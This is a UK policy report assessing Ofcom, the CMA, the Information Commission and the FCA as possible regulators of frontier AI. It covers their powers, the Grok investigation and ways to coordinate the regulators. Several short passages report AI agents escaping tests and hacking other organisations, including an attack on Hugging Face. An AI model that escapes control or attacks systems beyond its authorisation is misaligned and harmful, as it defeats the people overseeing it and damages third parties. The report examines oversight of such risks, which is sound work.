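**Fines.** If Ofcom thinks a provider has broken the law, it must issue a provisional decision and consider the provider's response before making a final one. Under Schedule 13, the maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of the provider's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A company with £20 billion in qualifying revenue could therefore face a fine of up to £2 billion. The 10% cap is more than three times the EU AI Act's percentage limit for providers of general-purpose models.

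Ofcom can ask a court to cut off a service's business support, such as payment processing and advertising (section 144), or to make internet providers and app stores block access to it (section 146). Sections 145 and 147 allow interim versions of both orders. In February 2026 Ofcom called blocking a significant intervention that it was unlikely to use routinely, because the law sets a high bar and blocking a site affects freedom of expression.

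### The Grok case

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress them. According to Vergnolle, the resulting pictures included at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, opened a formal investigation on 12 January and sent its first binding information requests the following week.

Ofcom was investigating X as a user-to-user service, so its questions were about the platform. It asked whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content and updated the assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). Ofcom also examined how easily users could report illegal images and how X's moderators responded. On 17 February it announced that its researchers would use their own accounts and devices to test X and the Grok account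 on the platform, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026).

Grok also exists as a separate service, where the Act limited what Ofcom could investigate. The Act doesn't cover a chatbot that lets people interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, doesn't search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and can't generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it doesn't cover everything the chatbot produces. If someone asked Grok for an illegal image on X, other users could see the result and Ofcom could investigate how X dealt with it. If someone generated the same image in the standalone service, Ofcom said it could not investigate the image's creation, only whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography.

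On 14 October Ofcom announced that it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had complied with its duties. Nine months after opening the case, it had not issued a provisional decision. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must set out its reasons and let X respond before making a final decision, so a fine before 2027 looked unlikely.

During the investigation, Ofcom found that accounts without verified ages could sometimes see pornography on X, and X fixed the problem. Ofcom then dropped that part of the case, although it still monitors the age checks. It kept the parts on illegal content, complaints and reporting.

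SpaceXAI also changed the standalone service, which Ofcom couldn't investigate for illegal images. In January it blocked images of real people in revealing clothes. Later it stopped people with UK internet addresses from generating or viewing pornography, and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with British users. Ofcom says these changes followed its engagement with the company. That's probably true, but the European Commission and the data protection regulator were also investigating, and British ministers were promising new law, so it is hard to say how much credit Ofcom deserves. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* also notes that Reuters had found Grok still producing sexualised images when users explicitly said the people in them had not consented.

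### The power to bring chatbots under the Act

After Ofcom explained what its powers did not cover, the government promised to "move fast to shut a legal loophole" (Yan, 2026, *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*). Narayan sounded less alarmed when he gave evidence on 25 February, saying that the Online Safety Act already covered most of the risk from chatbots and that there was "a theoretical possibility" of some gaps (transcript in Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*). By then Ofcom had said publicly that one of those gaps was preventing it from investigating illegal images.

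On 2 March ministers tabled an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, then in the House of Lords. Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, told peers that work with Ofcom had shown the Online Safety Act's "uneven application" to generative AI. The bill became law on 29 April 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability*, 2026). Section 248 of the new Act inserted section 216A into the Online Safety Act.

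The amending power is now law, but it only allows ministers to make regulations to bring more chatbots under the Act. In late November 2026, Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* still described stronger chatbot regulation as something the government "plans", so ministers do not seem to have used the power yet, and the gap Ofcom found in January remains.

Once ministers use this power, Ofcom could become a substantial AI regulator. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) explains what the regulations may contain. Ministers can put duties on providers of generative AI services that resemble the existing duties on illegal content, and they can exempt some services or set a threshold for inclusion. They can also give Ofcom the job of assessing the risks from these services and writing a code for them, and give it powers to gather information and enforce the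 rules.

Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power, because it lets ministers change an Act of Parliament by regulation. Both Houses must approve the regulations, but they cannot amend them. Owen Bennett, who used to run international online safety at Ofcom, told Yan that giving such power to "the minister of the day" set a worrying precedent for public trust. Other critics told her that companies could exploit the shorter process by lobbying a few ministers, or by arguing in court that Parliament had not properly considered the rules. Ministers justified the power on the grounds that AI services change quickly. Anyone drafting a frontier AI law will face the same choice between speed and scrutiny.

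Ministers can use the new power only to reduce risks to UK users from illegal AI-generated content, and from people using AI services to commit or facilitate the Act's "priority offences", a list of serious crimes. Lorna Woods, a law professor at Essex University who advises the Online Safety Act Network, told Yan that a bill about crime could produce only "a partial solution", because chatbots also cause problems such as addiction and poor mental health.

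Some of the dangers that worry frontier AI researchers would be covered. The priority offences include terrorism, so regulations could probably require a chatbot company to reduce the risk that its product helps someone plan an attack. But for a foreign service to count as having links with the UK, people in the UK must be able to use it. A model that only a company's own engineers in California can use wouldn't meet this condition, however dangerous it was.

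The same Act shows that Parliament can legislate about a model itself. It makes it a crime to make, possess or supply an AI model that someone has adapted to generate child sexual abuse images, or to make a tool for creating intimate images of people without their consent. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* also describes an offence of developing chatbots that generate certain prohibited content, but this may be a loose description of the image-generator offences, which are the only ones Osborne Clarke lists. Bans like these suit tools with no legitimate purpose, but a general-purpose model that can help with both vaccine research and a biological weapon needs a regulator to judge it.

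### Which powers would transfer

The table compares Ofcom's powers under the Online Safety Act with the frontier tasks from the previous section.

| Ofcom's present power | Frontier task it could serve | What Parliament would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Information notices (section 100) | Deciding which developers the law covers; checking their claims | Extend the purpose of a notice to frontier AI |
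| Watching a service's systems and tests (section 100) | Obtaining access to models | Add a right to test unreleased models and versions without safeguards |
| Skilled person reports (section 104) | Independent verification | Allow routine reports before release |
| Providers' risk assessments (sections 9 and 26) | Evidence for independent verification | Cover dangerous capabilities and loss of control, starting before release |
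| Codes of practice (section 41) | Applying risk thresholds | Write new duties for the codes to explain, with a faster way to update them |
| Fines (Schedule 13) | Punishing breaches | Add the new duties to those that Ofcom can enforce |
| Court orders to restrict a service (sections 144 to 147) | Stopping a service in Britain | Add an interim order that Ofcom can issue itself |
| None | Receiving incident reports | Create the duty and a team to receive the reports |
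| None | Pausing training or a first release | Create the power |

Information notices would need the least change. Section 100 already lets Ofcom request information from people outside the regulated companies, so Ofcom could arguably use it now to question a developer whose model runs inside someone else's social network. It could not ask the same developer about biological weapons tests on an unreleased model, because it doesn't need the answer for any of its online safety functions. A new Act could remove this limit by widening the purposes for which Ofcom can request information, and most of the High Court's reasoning would still apply if Parliament otherwise kept the wording. But the court did not decide how far the combined burden of repeated requests might count against a notice. A frontier regulator would write to the same ten companies repeatedly, so they would probably raise this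 point.

Skilled person reports would transfer almost as easily. Ofcom can already choose the expert, and the company already pays. But section 104 covers reports on whether a provider is failing, or might fail, to comply with its duties. The MPs who proposed a frontier regulator wanted independent checks on every high-risk system. Under their proposal, Ofcom would order reports routinely, from a small pool of experts, many of whom have worked for the companies or hope to.

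To fine foreign firms, Ofcom would need little more than a new set of duties to enforce. It might find frontier developers easier to fine than the obscure pornography sites it often pursues, because Google DeepMind is based in London and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there.

Getting access to models would be much harder. Ofcom can learn a good deal about whether a recommendation algorithm will show children harmful videos by watching what it chooses. But to test a frontier model, Ofcom would also need the right to run a version without the usual safeguards, and somewhere secure to do it.

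The Act gives Ofcom no power over a model before its release. It deals with what users encounter on a service, so Ofcom cannot use it to stop a training run or require a company to keep a model inside a secure environment. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, the attack didn't depend on a user posting anything illegal, and OpenAI had broken no online safety duty that Ofcom could enforce. The court orders wouldn't have helped either, because they could block ChatGPT in Britain but couldn't stop agents running in OpenAI's own systems.

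Other British regulators also generally lack the power to block an AI system before deployment. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan which of them could do so, the best example he could find was the data protection rules on automated decisions. He said that in most other areas, regulators check compliance after release. Ofcom is therefore no worse placed than the other candidates here, but its online safety experience gives it little advantage.

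### What Ofcom and others have said

By December 2026 no minister or parliamentary committee appears to have publicly proposed Ofcom as the frontier regulator, and Ofcom hasn't asked for the job. ControlAI's proposal for a security board inside a regulator would fit Ofcom as well as other regulators. The human rights committee questioned Ofcom officials and then recommended a new body, but it wanted a regulator for the whole economy, so its recommendation is little evidence of whether Ofcom could manage a narrower role.

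Ofcom has been cautious in public about its role. In February it said that it could act only on online harms covered by the Act, and that any change to its powers was a matter for government and Parliament. Almudena Lara, its policy director for child safety, later spoke of "a paradigm shift that is not fully encompassed within the act", according to Biometric Update's *UK online safety debate turns to who enforces age restrictions*. She was discussing children, chatbots and agents, so she probably wasn't asking for power over frontier models.

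Ofcom's strategic approach to AI, first published in 2024, is technology-neutral. Ofcom holds companies responsible for results, such as a safe website or a reliable phone network, whatever technology they use, and they generally do not need its permission to use AI. This works well for a broadcaster that uses AI to write subtitles. A frontier AI regulator, however, would have to intervene because of what a technology can do, sometimes before it has any users. Ofcom's staff could learn to work that way, but they would need to use both approaches at once.

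Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, wants a "very active interventionist state" online. Her department took over sponsorship of Ofcom in July 2026, when Burnham abolished DSIT, so any plan to expand the regulator would probably need her support. But she has acknowledged problems with enforcing the Online Safety Act, telling the Guardian that "Laws are only as good as the ability to enforce them", according to Daily Sabah's *UK signals broader tech regulations beyond U-16 social media ban*. She might see overseeing frontier AI as a natural extension of Ofcom's work, or as a distraction while it still struggles with its current job.

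### The case for Ofcom

Parliament could copy section 100 into an Act for a new body with very little drafting, but the new body would lack Ofcom's staff, who have used the power against Meta, X and TikTok and then defended it in court. Yan cites Ofcom's 2025 count of 28 investigations into 92 services under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom's staff will have learned from those cases how large technology companies answer awkward questions and how much evidence a decision needs to survive a legal challenge, which a new regulator would learn slowly. A new body could recruit some of these staff, but it would be taking them from Ofcom while Ofcom still needed them.

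Ofcom's existing work also resembles what a frontier AI regulator would do. When Ofcom opened the X investigation, it described its job as judging whether sites and apps had taken "appropriate steps" to protect people. Its investigators ask whether a company understood the risks of its service and took good enough precautions, so they don't have to rule on every post. A frontier regulator would ask much the same about a developer's safety plan. Ofcom would need help with the science, which is different, but its staff already have practice in telling a serious risk assessment from one written to satisfy lawyers.

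Ofcom will probably become an AI regulator even if it isn't given frontier oversight. If ministers use section 216A, it will have to study the risks of generative AI services, write rules for them and investigate their providers. Chatbots would be a large part of this work, since Ofcom's November survey found that 81% of British children aged 8 to 17 had used one in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults. OpenAI and Google would then answer to Ofcom for their chatbots, while a separate frontier regulator would question them about the underlying models, often using the same documents.

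Having one regulator for both chatbots and the models behind them matters most when a fault could be fixed in either. Suppose a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager to harm himself. The company could add a filter to the chatbot, or it could retrain the model, which would also help every other business that uses the model. If Ofcom regulated both, it could compare the two remedies and order the better one. With two regulators, Ofcom might accept the filter because it regulated only the chatbot, and the frontier regulator might never hear about the case.

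Ofcom can also put pressure on the large companies through its dealings with them over other services. A company that will later need to discuss its video service with Ofcom has a reason to cooperate on its AI model. The changes to standalone Grok offer some support for this, although other regulators were also involved. The effect would be weaker for Anthropic, which has no social network and much less business with Ofcom.

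Ofcom's independence would help when the government disliked a decision. A minister trying to persuade an AI company to build a data centre in Wales could not order Ofcom to drop a case against that company. A new body could have the same legal protection, but a young regulator with a small budget and no public reputation may find it harder to resist informal pressure from the Treasury than Ofcom, which has been making decisions that annoy powerful companies since 2003.

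Supporters of Ofcom could ask Parliament to supply the missing powers in a separate frontier AI Act, which would give Ofcom new duties without stretching the definition of a user-to-user service to cover a training run. They could also ask for a dedicated board and director inside Ofcom, so that the people overseeing frontier AI weren't also dealing with broadband prices. AISI would do the testing, and Ofcom would use the results. Ofcom also has some cyber security experience from regulating telecoms, which is more relevant to the problem of AI agents escaping than anything in the Online Safety Act.

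The Grok case is the most awkward evidence for supporters of giving Ofcom this role. Anyone with an X account could see the harm, and Ofcom acted within a week of contacting the company, but nine months later it still had no provisional decision. Some of that delay comes from the company's right to a fair hearing, which any statutory regulator would have to respect, and interim orders would avoid part of it. But Ofcom has said it would rarely seek to block a service, which is reasonable where its decisions affect free speech. A frontier AI regulator might have to stop a release at short notice with incomplete evidence, and Ofcom's record so far doesn't show whether its leaders would be willing to do that.

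## The Competition and Markets Authority and the Information Commission as hosts

Two other British regulators already deal with the large AI developers. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began studying the market for their models in May 2023, six months before Sunak's government founded AISI. The Information Commission spent two years questioning most of the leading developers about the data they train on. The CMA was examining whether companies could compete fairly and the Information Commission whether they were using people's data lawfully, so neither was looking for dangerous models.

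### The CMA and the market for models

By law, the CMA must seek to promote competition for the benefit of consumers. It investigates cartels, reviews mergers and enforces consumer law. Its work on AI began with foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other businesses adapt for their own products. These include frontier models.

The CMA published its first review in September 2023 and an update in April 2024. The update counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. The CMA worried that these companies could use their control of chips, data and popular products to shut out rivals. The reviews produced six principles, which Almond and Hayter (2025) present in *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models* as the result of extensive consultation. Most concern matters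 such as access to chips and data, or choice between models. The principle closest to safety is transparency, under which customers should know about a model's risks and limitations. The principles are not binding, and the CMA said at the start that it would leave safety and security to the government and other regulators.

The CMA also examined several deals between large technology companies and AI developers, and blocked none of them. In 2024 it decided that it could not investigate Amazon's investment in Anthropic, partly because Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed the £70 million threshold in the merger rules, even though it was already one of the world's leading frontier developers.

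### Strategic market status

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 strengthened the CMA's powers by allowing it, through a specialist unit, to write rules for individual large technology companies.

Before the CMA can give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity such as search, it must investigate the company, normally for up to nine months. It must find that the company has substantial and entrenched market power in that activity and a position of strategic significance. The CMA has to look at least five years ahead, so a brief lead over competitors is not enough. The company's group must also have an annual turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The status lasts five years and applies only to the activity that the CMA investigated.

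The CMA can then impose conduct requirements, which are rules about how the company treats its users and other businesses. Each rule must serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. The CMA has six months to investigate a suspected breach, and in urgent cases it can issue an interim order without going to court. It can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. It can also demand information from abroad, make the company run a test or demonstration, and require a report from a skilled person.

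The CMA has so far designated Google in search, and Google and Apple in mobile platforms. Microsoft would be the third company designated, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip*. The CMA opened its investigation into Microsoft in May 2026, proposed designation in October and must decide by February.

AI already comes up often in this work. In June the CMA ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI features. In September it proposed that Google offer AI assistants such as ChatGPT alongside search engines when someone sets up an Android phone, as Cyprus Mail's *Google faces UK push to put AI assistants on Android* (2026) reported. If it designates Microsoft, the CMA plans to examine whether other AI companies can compete fairly with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. These rules are useful, but they only affect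 which AI products people can choose and on what terms.

### Would a competition test catch a dangerous model?

Suppose a start-up with 200 employees trains a model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and sells access to a few thousand laboratories. Its turnover is far below either threshold, and it has no entrenched market power because its customers could easily switch to a competitor. The CMA therefore couldn't designate it, however many people the model might kill, and might even welcome it as a competitor to Google.

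A larger developer could pass the turnover test. But the CMA would still have to show that the developer's market power was likely to last, which is difficult while several companies keep overtaking one another.

If Google had trained the same model, the CMA would have only a limited basis for acting. When it designated Google in search, it included the AI summaries above the results but left out the Gemini assistant, which it promised to keep under review. Even if it added Gemini, any rule would have to serve one of the three permitted aims. The CMA could perhaps use "trust and transparency" to make Google tell users about the model's limitations. It probably couldn't use any of the three aims to keep the model off the market, because withholding a product doesn't make dealing fairer or choices more open.

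The regime is also slow. The CMA opened its investigation into Google search in January 2025, designated the company that October and imposed the requirements on publishers' content in June 2026, 17 months after the investigation began. The CMA can fine Google only if the company later breaks the rules.

Consumer law would cover more developers, because it applies to businesses of any size. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) said that companies must not mislead customers about an AI product or leave out key information. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover. If a developer advertised a model as safe while hiding test results that showed the opposite, the CMA would have a decent case. But the law protects people as customers, and most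 victims of a biological weapon built with a model's help would not have bought the model. A developer that made no safety claims would also be harder to pursue.

Parliament could give the CMA frontier AI duties that don't depend on market power or consumer harm, but its duty to promote competition would remain. If three developers agreed to delay a risky kind of training, for example, the CMA would have to consider whether they had formed a cartel. Having one regulator that could assess both the danger and the agreement would be of some advantage, but the CMA's staff would be more used to breaking up such agreements than encouraging them.

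### Pressure for growth

Ministers have pushed the CMA to do more for economic growth. In January 2025 they replaced its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with an interim chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business. That May they issued a strategic steer, a formal statement of priorities, in which they asked the CMA to support growth and investment. The steer doesn't bind the CMA in individual cases, but its leaders may feel pressure to follow it after seeing ministers remove the previous chair.

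The clearest sign of a softer approach is in cloud computing. In July 2025 an independent group within the CMA recommended that it investigate Microsoft and Amazon for strategic market status in cloud services. By October 2026 the CMA had still not opened those investigations and was relying on voluntary changes, such as ending fees for moving data to another provider, as The Indian Express reported. The steer may have contributed to this, although the CMA could also have decided that voluntary changes would help customers sooner. Growth pressure hasn't stopped it from regulating Google or pursuing Microsoft's business software.

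For frontier AI, the change of chair is more worrying than the steer. A regulator that stopped a major release would probably anger investors the government favours, and it would need a chair who expected to keep the job afterwards.

### What the Information Commission can do

The Information Commission enforces the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), which covers organisations that handle personal data (information about an identifiable living person). The Commission's main objective is to secure an appropriate level of protection for that data. The regulation applies to small start-ups as well as to Google, and to foreign companies that offer services to people in Britain or monitor their behaviour there.

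The Commission can issue information notices, inspect how a company handles data and order it to stop. It can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Organisations must generally report a breach of personal data within 72 hours if it puts people at risk, so the Commission already has staff who receive urgent incident reports. A company must assess the risks before it starts any high-risk use of personal data, and must consult the Commission before starting if it cannot reduce a high risk.

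An order to stop using personal data could halt a training run, because developers struggle to separate personal data from other data collected from the web. The Commission has come fairly close to halting one by persuasion. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on British users' Facebook and Instagram posts after the regulator raised concerns, and resumed it three months later with changes. *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (ICO, 2026) presents such pauses as a result of the regulator's work with Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta. (The Commission still uses the initials ICO, from its former name.) But Meta's pause applied only to the Facebook and Instagram posts, so the company could continue training on other data.

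Enforcement against foreign companies has been slow. The ICO fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal ruled the following year that the ICO had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal didn't reverse that ruling until October 2025. According to the ICO, TikTok accepted a 2023 fine of £12.7 million only in September 2026, when it withdrew its appeals.

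### Two years with the developers

The Commission's best qualification is the programme it set up in 2025 to supervise foundation model developers. It chose 11 companies by their likelihood of breaking the law, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data. On 8 October 2026 it published the results for ten of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The list includes most of the leading frontier developers and a Chinese company, although the selection criteria did not include how dangerous a model's capabilities were.

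The Commission paused its engagement with the eleventh company, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into Grok, which was still under way in October. Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* says the investigation covers possible data protection breaches and their potential to fuel harmful sexualised material. Separating the two processes makes sense, because a company is unlikely to speak freely to a supervisor that may use its answers to fine it. But it also means the Commission's success with ten out of ten companies excludes the one it suspected of the most serious breaches.

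The supervisors mainly examined whether developers had a lawful basis for training on personal data. Most developers rely on "legitimate interests", which lets a company use data without consent if it has a genuine purpose, needs the data for it and doesn't unfairly override people's rights. The company has to weigh these points in a written assessment. According to TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), the Commission found assessments that lacked evidence that the data was necessary or didn't explain whether the company could have collected it another way. It also found vague privacy notices and blanket refusals when people tried to exercise their rights. National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model* noted that many developers didn't know well enough whether their training data contained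 personal data.

In response, the developers rewrote their assessments, published clearer notices about training and improved how people can make requests, or promised to do so. They also agreed to provide evidence that their safeguards work. The Commission is monitoring whether they keep these promises.

This is quite similar to part of a frontier regulator's job. Someone at the Commission has read a developer's account of its own risks, judged it inadequate and made the company find evidence. The same person would need scientific help to do this with a biological weapons assessment, but would already know how the company writes such documents and whom to call about them.

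The results are modest for two years' work, though, and they came through cooperation. The Commission also concluded that current training practices make it technically difficult to comply with data protection law, and Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that it was raising the problem with the government. Choosing that route was probably sensible, because ordering ten companies to stop would have taken away tools that millions of people use. But a frontier regulator might also find that every leading company fails the same requirement and none can easily fix it, when the danger is much more serious. The programme doesn't show that the Commission would order them to stop in that case.

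### The hacking incidents and AI agents

When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, the Commission said it was monitoring developments closely. LBC's *UK data watchdog monitors rogue AI agents after multiple hacking incidents* noted that the Commission had announced no formal investigation.

By October the ICO had confirmed that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI about recent tests and deployments of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited human supervision. It wanted to know what risk assessments and safeguards had been in place at the time. A frontier regulator would ask the same questions, but it would want the answers within hours of the attack. AISI's inclusion is also awkward, because if the Commission became the frontier regulator and relied on AISI's tests,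 it might have to investigate the institute that supplied its evidence.

On the day it published the supervision results, the Commission opened a six-week call for evidence on agents, with 45 questions on topics including security, accountability and automated decisions. It has already indicated that companies should choose deliberately how much freedom to give an agent, limit the tools it can use and require human approval for high-risk actions, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). The Commission also suggested registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. A company that followed this advice only to protect customer records would also find it easier to notice an agent escaping a test.

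Malcolm (2026) says in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that the guidance will arrive in spring 2027. Meta launched Muse in Britain before then and needed no general approval from the Commission or the CMA. On launch day, the two regulators published joint advice for users, such as granting only limited access to their accounts at first.

### Where personal data runs out

The Commission's authority over developers depends entirely on personal data. Instructions for making a nerve agent contain none, and neither does the genetic sequence of a virus. If a developer trained a model only on chemistry and virology data that contained no personal data, the Commission would have no power over that training. It could act if the developer later mishandled its customers' details, but that would be unrelated to the danger of chemical or biological weapons.

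Most frontier developers train on personal data, which gives the Commission grounds to get involved. According to Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI*, the Commission holds that the finished model may also fall under data protection law if someone could use it to single out a person, link records about them or extract their data. The Commission decides this case by case. Developers can and should reduce these privacy risks by filtering training data and testing what the model reveals, but the model might then fall outside the law while remaining just as good at designing weapons.

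Even when data protection law applies, it regulates how a company treats the people in the data. A developer could have a lawful basis, write a clear privacy notice and answer every request on time, and still release a model that escapes human control. The hacking incidents are a partial exception, because companies must keep personal data secure and an agent that breaks into a company's systems may expose customer records. But the Commission could act on tests that a foreign company runs abroad only if they also had a sufficient link to Britain. An agent that attacked a power station's controls without accessing personal data would be outside its remit.

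Parliament may also change the law that the Commission enforces. The UK government's *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data‑intensive technologies* (July 2026) asks for evidence on whether AI means data regulation needs targeted changes or "more fundamental reform". If Parliament relaxed the rules on training data, the Commission would lose some of its influence over developers.

The organisation has had a difficult year. Information Commissioner John Edwards resigned in June, and chief executive Paul Arnold temporarily took over his responsibilities, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point*. At the end of September, a board replaced the single commissioner, who had held all the regulator's powers by law. A board might suit frontier AI better, since several people could examine a decision to stop a release, but this one is still learning its existing job. The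 regulator has also been under pressure to support growth. In January 2026, two ministers asked it to build on its earlier growth commitments and publish a plan for "safe AI-powered innovation", according to its reply (ICO, 2026).

### How the candidates compare

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is a weaker candidate than the Competition and Markets Authority or the Information Commission. It has strong powers over banks, insurers and investment firms, and long experience with skilled person reports. But a frontier developer doesn't need the FCA's permission to train or sell a model unless it also offers regulated financial services. The Treasury can designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, which lets the financial regulators set rules for the services it provides to banks and insurers. An AI developer that many banks rely on could one day be designated, but the rules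 would cover only those services.

| Regulator | Main legal objective | Useful powers | Record with AI developers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Further the interests of citizens and consumers in communications | Information notices, skilled person reports, fines of up to 10% of revenue | Still investigating X over Grok | Little power over a model outside an online service |
| CMA | Promote competition for the benefit of consumers | Can require tests, issue interim orders and fine up to 10% of turnover | Reviewed the foundation model market; regulates Google's AI search features | Digital markets powers require market power; consumer law mainly protects customers |
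| Information Commission | Protect personal data | Can inspect companies, stop data use and fine up to 4% of turnover; receives breach reports | Secured changes or promises from ten developers; investigating Grok | No authority where there is no personal data |
| FCA | Make financial markets work well | Authorises firms, commissions skilled person reports and can impose unlimited fines | Mostly concerned with financial firms' use of AI | Most developers fall outside its remit |

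A new Act could fill the gaps in the last column for any of the four regulators, so purpose and experience are better grounds for choosing between them than current powers.

On that basis, the Information Commission looks like a stronger host than the CMA. It has supervised most of the relevant developers directly and already expects companies to reduce risks to people before they start. The CMA has better tools for dealing with very large companies, and its interim orders would be worth copying into any frontier AI law. But its staff are used to trying to widen customers' choice of products, while a frontier regulator would sometimes have to remove a product from the market.

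## Dividing the work among several regulators

Parliament could also divide the work among these regulators. Ofcom could oversee the chatbots that people use, the Information Commission could check developers' risk assessments, and the CMA could watch the deals between developers. Each would do the part closest to its present work. But all three would regulate the same ten or so companies, often over the same model, so someone would have to coordinate them.

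### A forum without powers

The CMA, Ofcom and the data protection regulator founded the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in July 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority became a full member the following April. The forum has a chief executive and a small staff, and its members publish a joint work plan every year. Its early work on AI was mostly research. In a 2022 paper on auditing algorithms, the members noted that auditors had no agreed standards to check a system against, a problem that a frontier AI regulator would also face.

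The AI and Digital Hub, a one-year pilot that the members began in April 2024, was more practical. A business with a question for at least two of the regulators could ask it once and get a joint answer. For example, a start-up with an AI tool for mortgage advice didn't have to ask the FCA about the advice and the data protection regulator about the customer records separately. The service was free, but the answers were informal and didn't bind the regulators. That suits a small firm that wants to obey the law but isn't sure how. But OpenAI can pay lawyers to answer such questions, and a frontier regulator's hardest cases would involve a company that understood the rules and disagreed with them.

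In 2026 the members held a Responsible AI Forum and turned to AI agents. In November they issued a joint statement on protecting people and businesses in an "agentic economy", according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Another of the society's *Tech-law round-ups* reported that they also wrote to ministers about personal AI agents. In the letter, they said they expect firms launching these products to meet their existing legal duties, assess the risks and put safeguards in place. They also urged telecoms and financial companies to talk to regulators early.

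Guidance like this saves a company from reading four documents that might contradict one another. But the DRCF has no legal powers of its own, so it can't demand documents, fine anyone, or order a member to open or drop an investigation. If Ofcom and the CMA disagree about a developer, they can keep talking until one gives way, or each can act on its own view.

The forum also can't give its members a power that they all lack. None of the four can demand an unreleased model, so dividing the work among them would require an Act of Parliament, as would giving it all to Ofcom.

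### The Lords' case for a statutory board

In December 2021, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee proposed putting the DRCF into law. Its report, *Digital regulation: joined-up and accountable*, argued that cooperation was too important to depend on the goodwill of whoever ran the regulators at the time. The committee recommended legal duties to consult and cooperate, and a Digital Regulation Board to replace the DRCF, with an independent chair and the power to settle conflicts between its members. It also recommended a joint committee of MPs and peers to scrutinise digital regulation as a whole.

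The government declined in 2022. It agreed that coordination mattered, but preferred to keep the forum voluntary and see how it developed. This was reasonable when the forum was less than two years old and the main worry was inconsistent guidance. Regulators can sort out inconsistent guidance over several months, but they would have much less time to agree on whether to stop an imminent release.

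### What a statutory forum would need

A company needs to know which regulator is in charge of it. European data protection law assigns a lead authority, normally the regulator in the country where the company has its main European base, which is why Ireland's regulator leads on Meta and Google. Britain would need another way to choose. The CMA regulates Google's search engine, Ofcom regulates YouTube and the Information Commission has supervised Google's use of training data, so any of the three could claim to be Google's lead. Anthropic has little to do with Ofcom or the CMA, which makes the Information Commission its natural lead.

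If different developers had different lead regulators, two companies could receive different orders about the same dangerous capability. The arrangement would also be wasteful. If ten developers were divided among three regulators, each regulator would oversee only three or four, but would still need its own scientists, secure computers and night-time duty officers. Parliament could instead name one lead regulator for all the developers, though that regulator would then be doing most of a host regulator's job.

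The regulators would also need legal routes for sharing what they learn. The laws governing all four DRCF members make it a crime for staff to disclose certain information they obtain through their work, unless an exception applies. Parliament wrote those exceptions for the regulators' current functions. If Ofcom asks a company about child safety and receives an email in which an engineer warns that the next model is alarmingly good at virology, an Ofcom official should be able to send that email to the frontier lead and AISI the same afternoon, without asking lawyers whether it would be an offence. A frontier AI Act could add an exception for this purpose. It should probably also limit how the recipients can use the information, because a company that expects every regulator to read its answers will write them more carefully and say less.

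Regulators that share the work need a rule for settling disagreements. In the European system, other countries' regulators can object to the lead regulator's draft decision, and a board of all the regulators settles the dispute. In December 2020 Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for failing to explain properly how it used people's data. Other regulators objected, the board intervened, and nine months later the fine was €225 million. The procedure corrected a proposal that other regulators thought too lenient, but nine months is much too long when a developer is about to release a model.

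British competition law has a quicker rule. The CMA shares its powers over cartels and abuse of dominance with regulators including Ofcom and the FCA, and if they can't agree who should take a case, the CMA decides. The rule doesn't cover what the chosen regulator should do. A frontier AI Act could go a little further by letting the lead regulator's interim order take effect immediately and giving the other regulators a short period to object.

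One person or board has to make the decision and defend it. A committee of four chief executives would be a bad place to decide whether to pause a training run, because each would have to reconcile the vote with a different statutory duty and could later tell Parliament that the others had insisted. Responsibility would be clearer if a lead regulator decided after consulting the others for a day. But that arrangement is hard to distinguish from a single host regulator that consults people, so changes that help the committee act quickly also reduce how far it divides the work.

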